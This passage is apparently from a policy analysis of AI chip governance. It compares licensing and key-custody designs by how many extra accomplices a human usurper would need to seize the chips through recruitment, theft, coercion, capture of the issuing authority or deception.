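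The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient would gather all the chips into monitored facilities, with inspectors on site. This would leave a usurper with fewer buildings to capture. But if the inspectors came from the other four governments, the usurper would have to deceive them, win them over or throw them out. Throwing them out would alert their governments, which could respond the same day with half-day licences.

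### The designs compared

The estimates below are for a usurper who is a head of state and whose police, regulator and hackers obey. This usurper needs the chips for longer than their current licence lasts, has no unlocked chips, and can't defeat the lock. Each figure is how many more willing people the usurper needs. Most of the zeros under theft and coercion would be higher for a company head without police.

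Agents sent to coerce people abroad count as recruits because they would know what they were doing and could easily defect. The count uses the Belfast rate of five per household. The last design assumes that hackers can't copy a key out of an HSM, that two officials in each government approve every renewal on separate screens, and that each government relies on its own inspector.

| Design | Recruitment | Theft | Coercion | Control of the issuing authority | Deception | Smallest |
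|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 quorum in one building at home | 3 custodians | 0 | 0 | 2 replacements | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with batch keys, a public log and keys that erase on tampering | 3 custodians | 0 | 0 | 2 replacements | 0 | 0 |
| The same quorum, with a two-day delay in which one person abroad can cancel | 4: custodians and canceller | 1: canceller | 1: canceller | 3: replacements and canceller | 0 | 0 |
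| Threshold signatures by holders in seven countries, three needed | 2 holders abroad | 0, if hackers break into two devices | About 10 agents | 2 holders who obey | 0 | 0 |
| Three of five governments, automatic renewal | 2 foreign officials | 0, if hackers reach two keys | About 10 agents | 2 foreign leaders | 0 | 0 |
| Three of five governments, half-day licences that people approve | 4 foreign officials | 2 insiders abroad | About 20 agents | 2 foreign leaders | 2 inspectors who lie | 2 |
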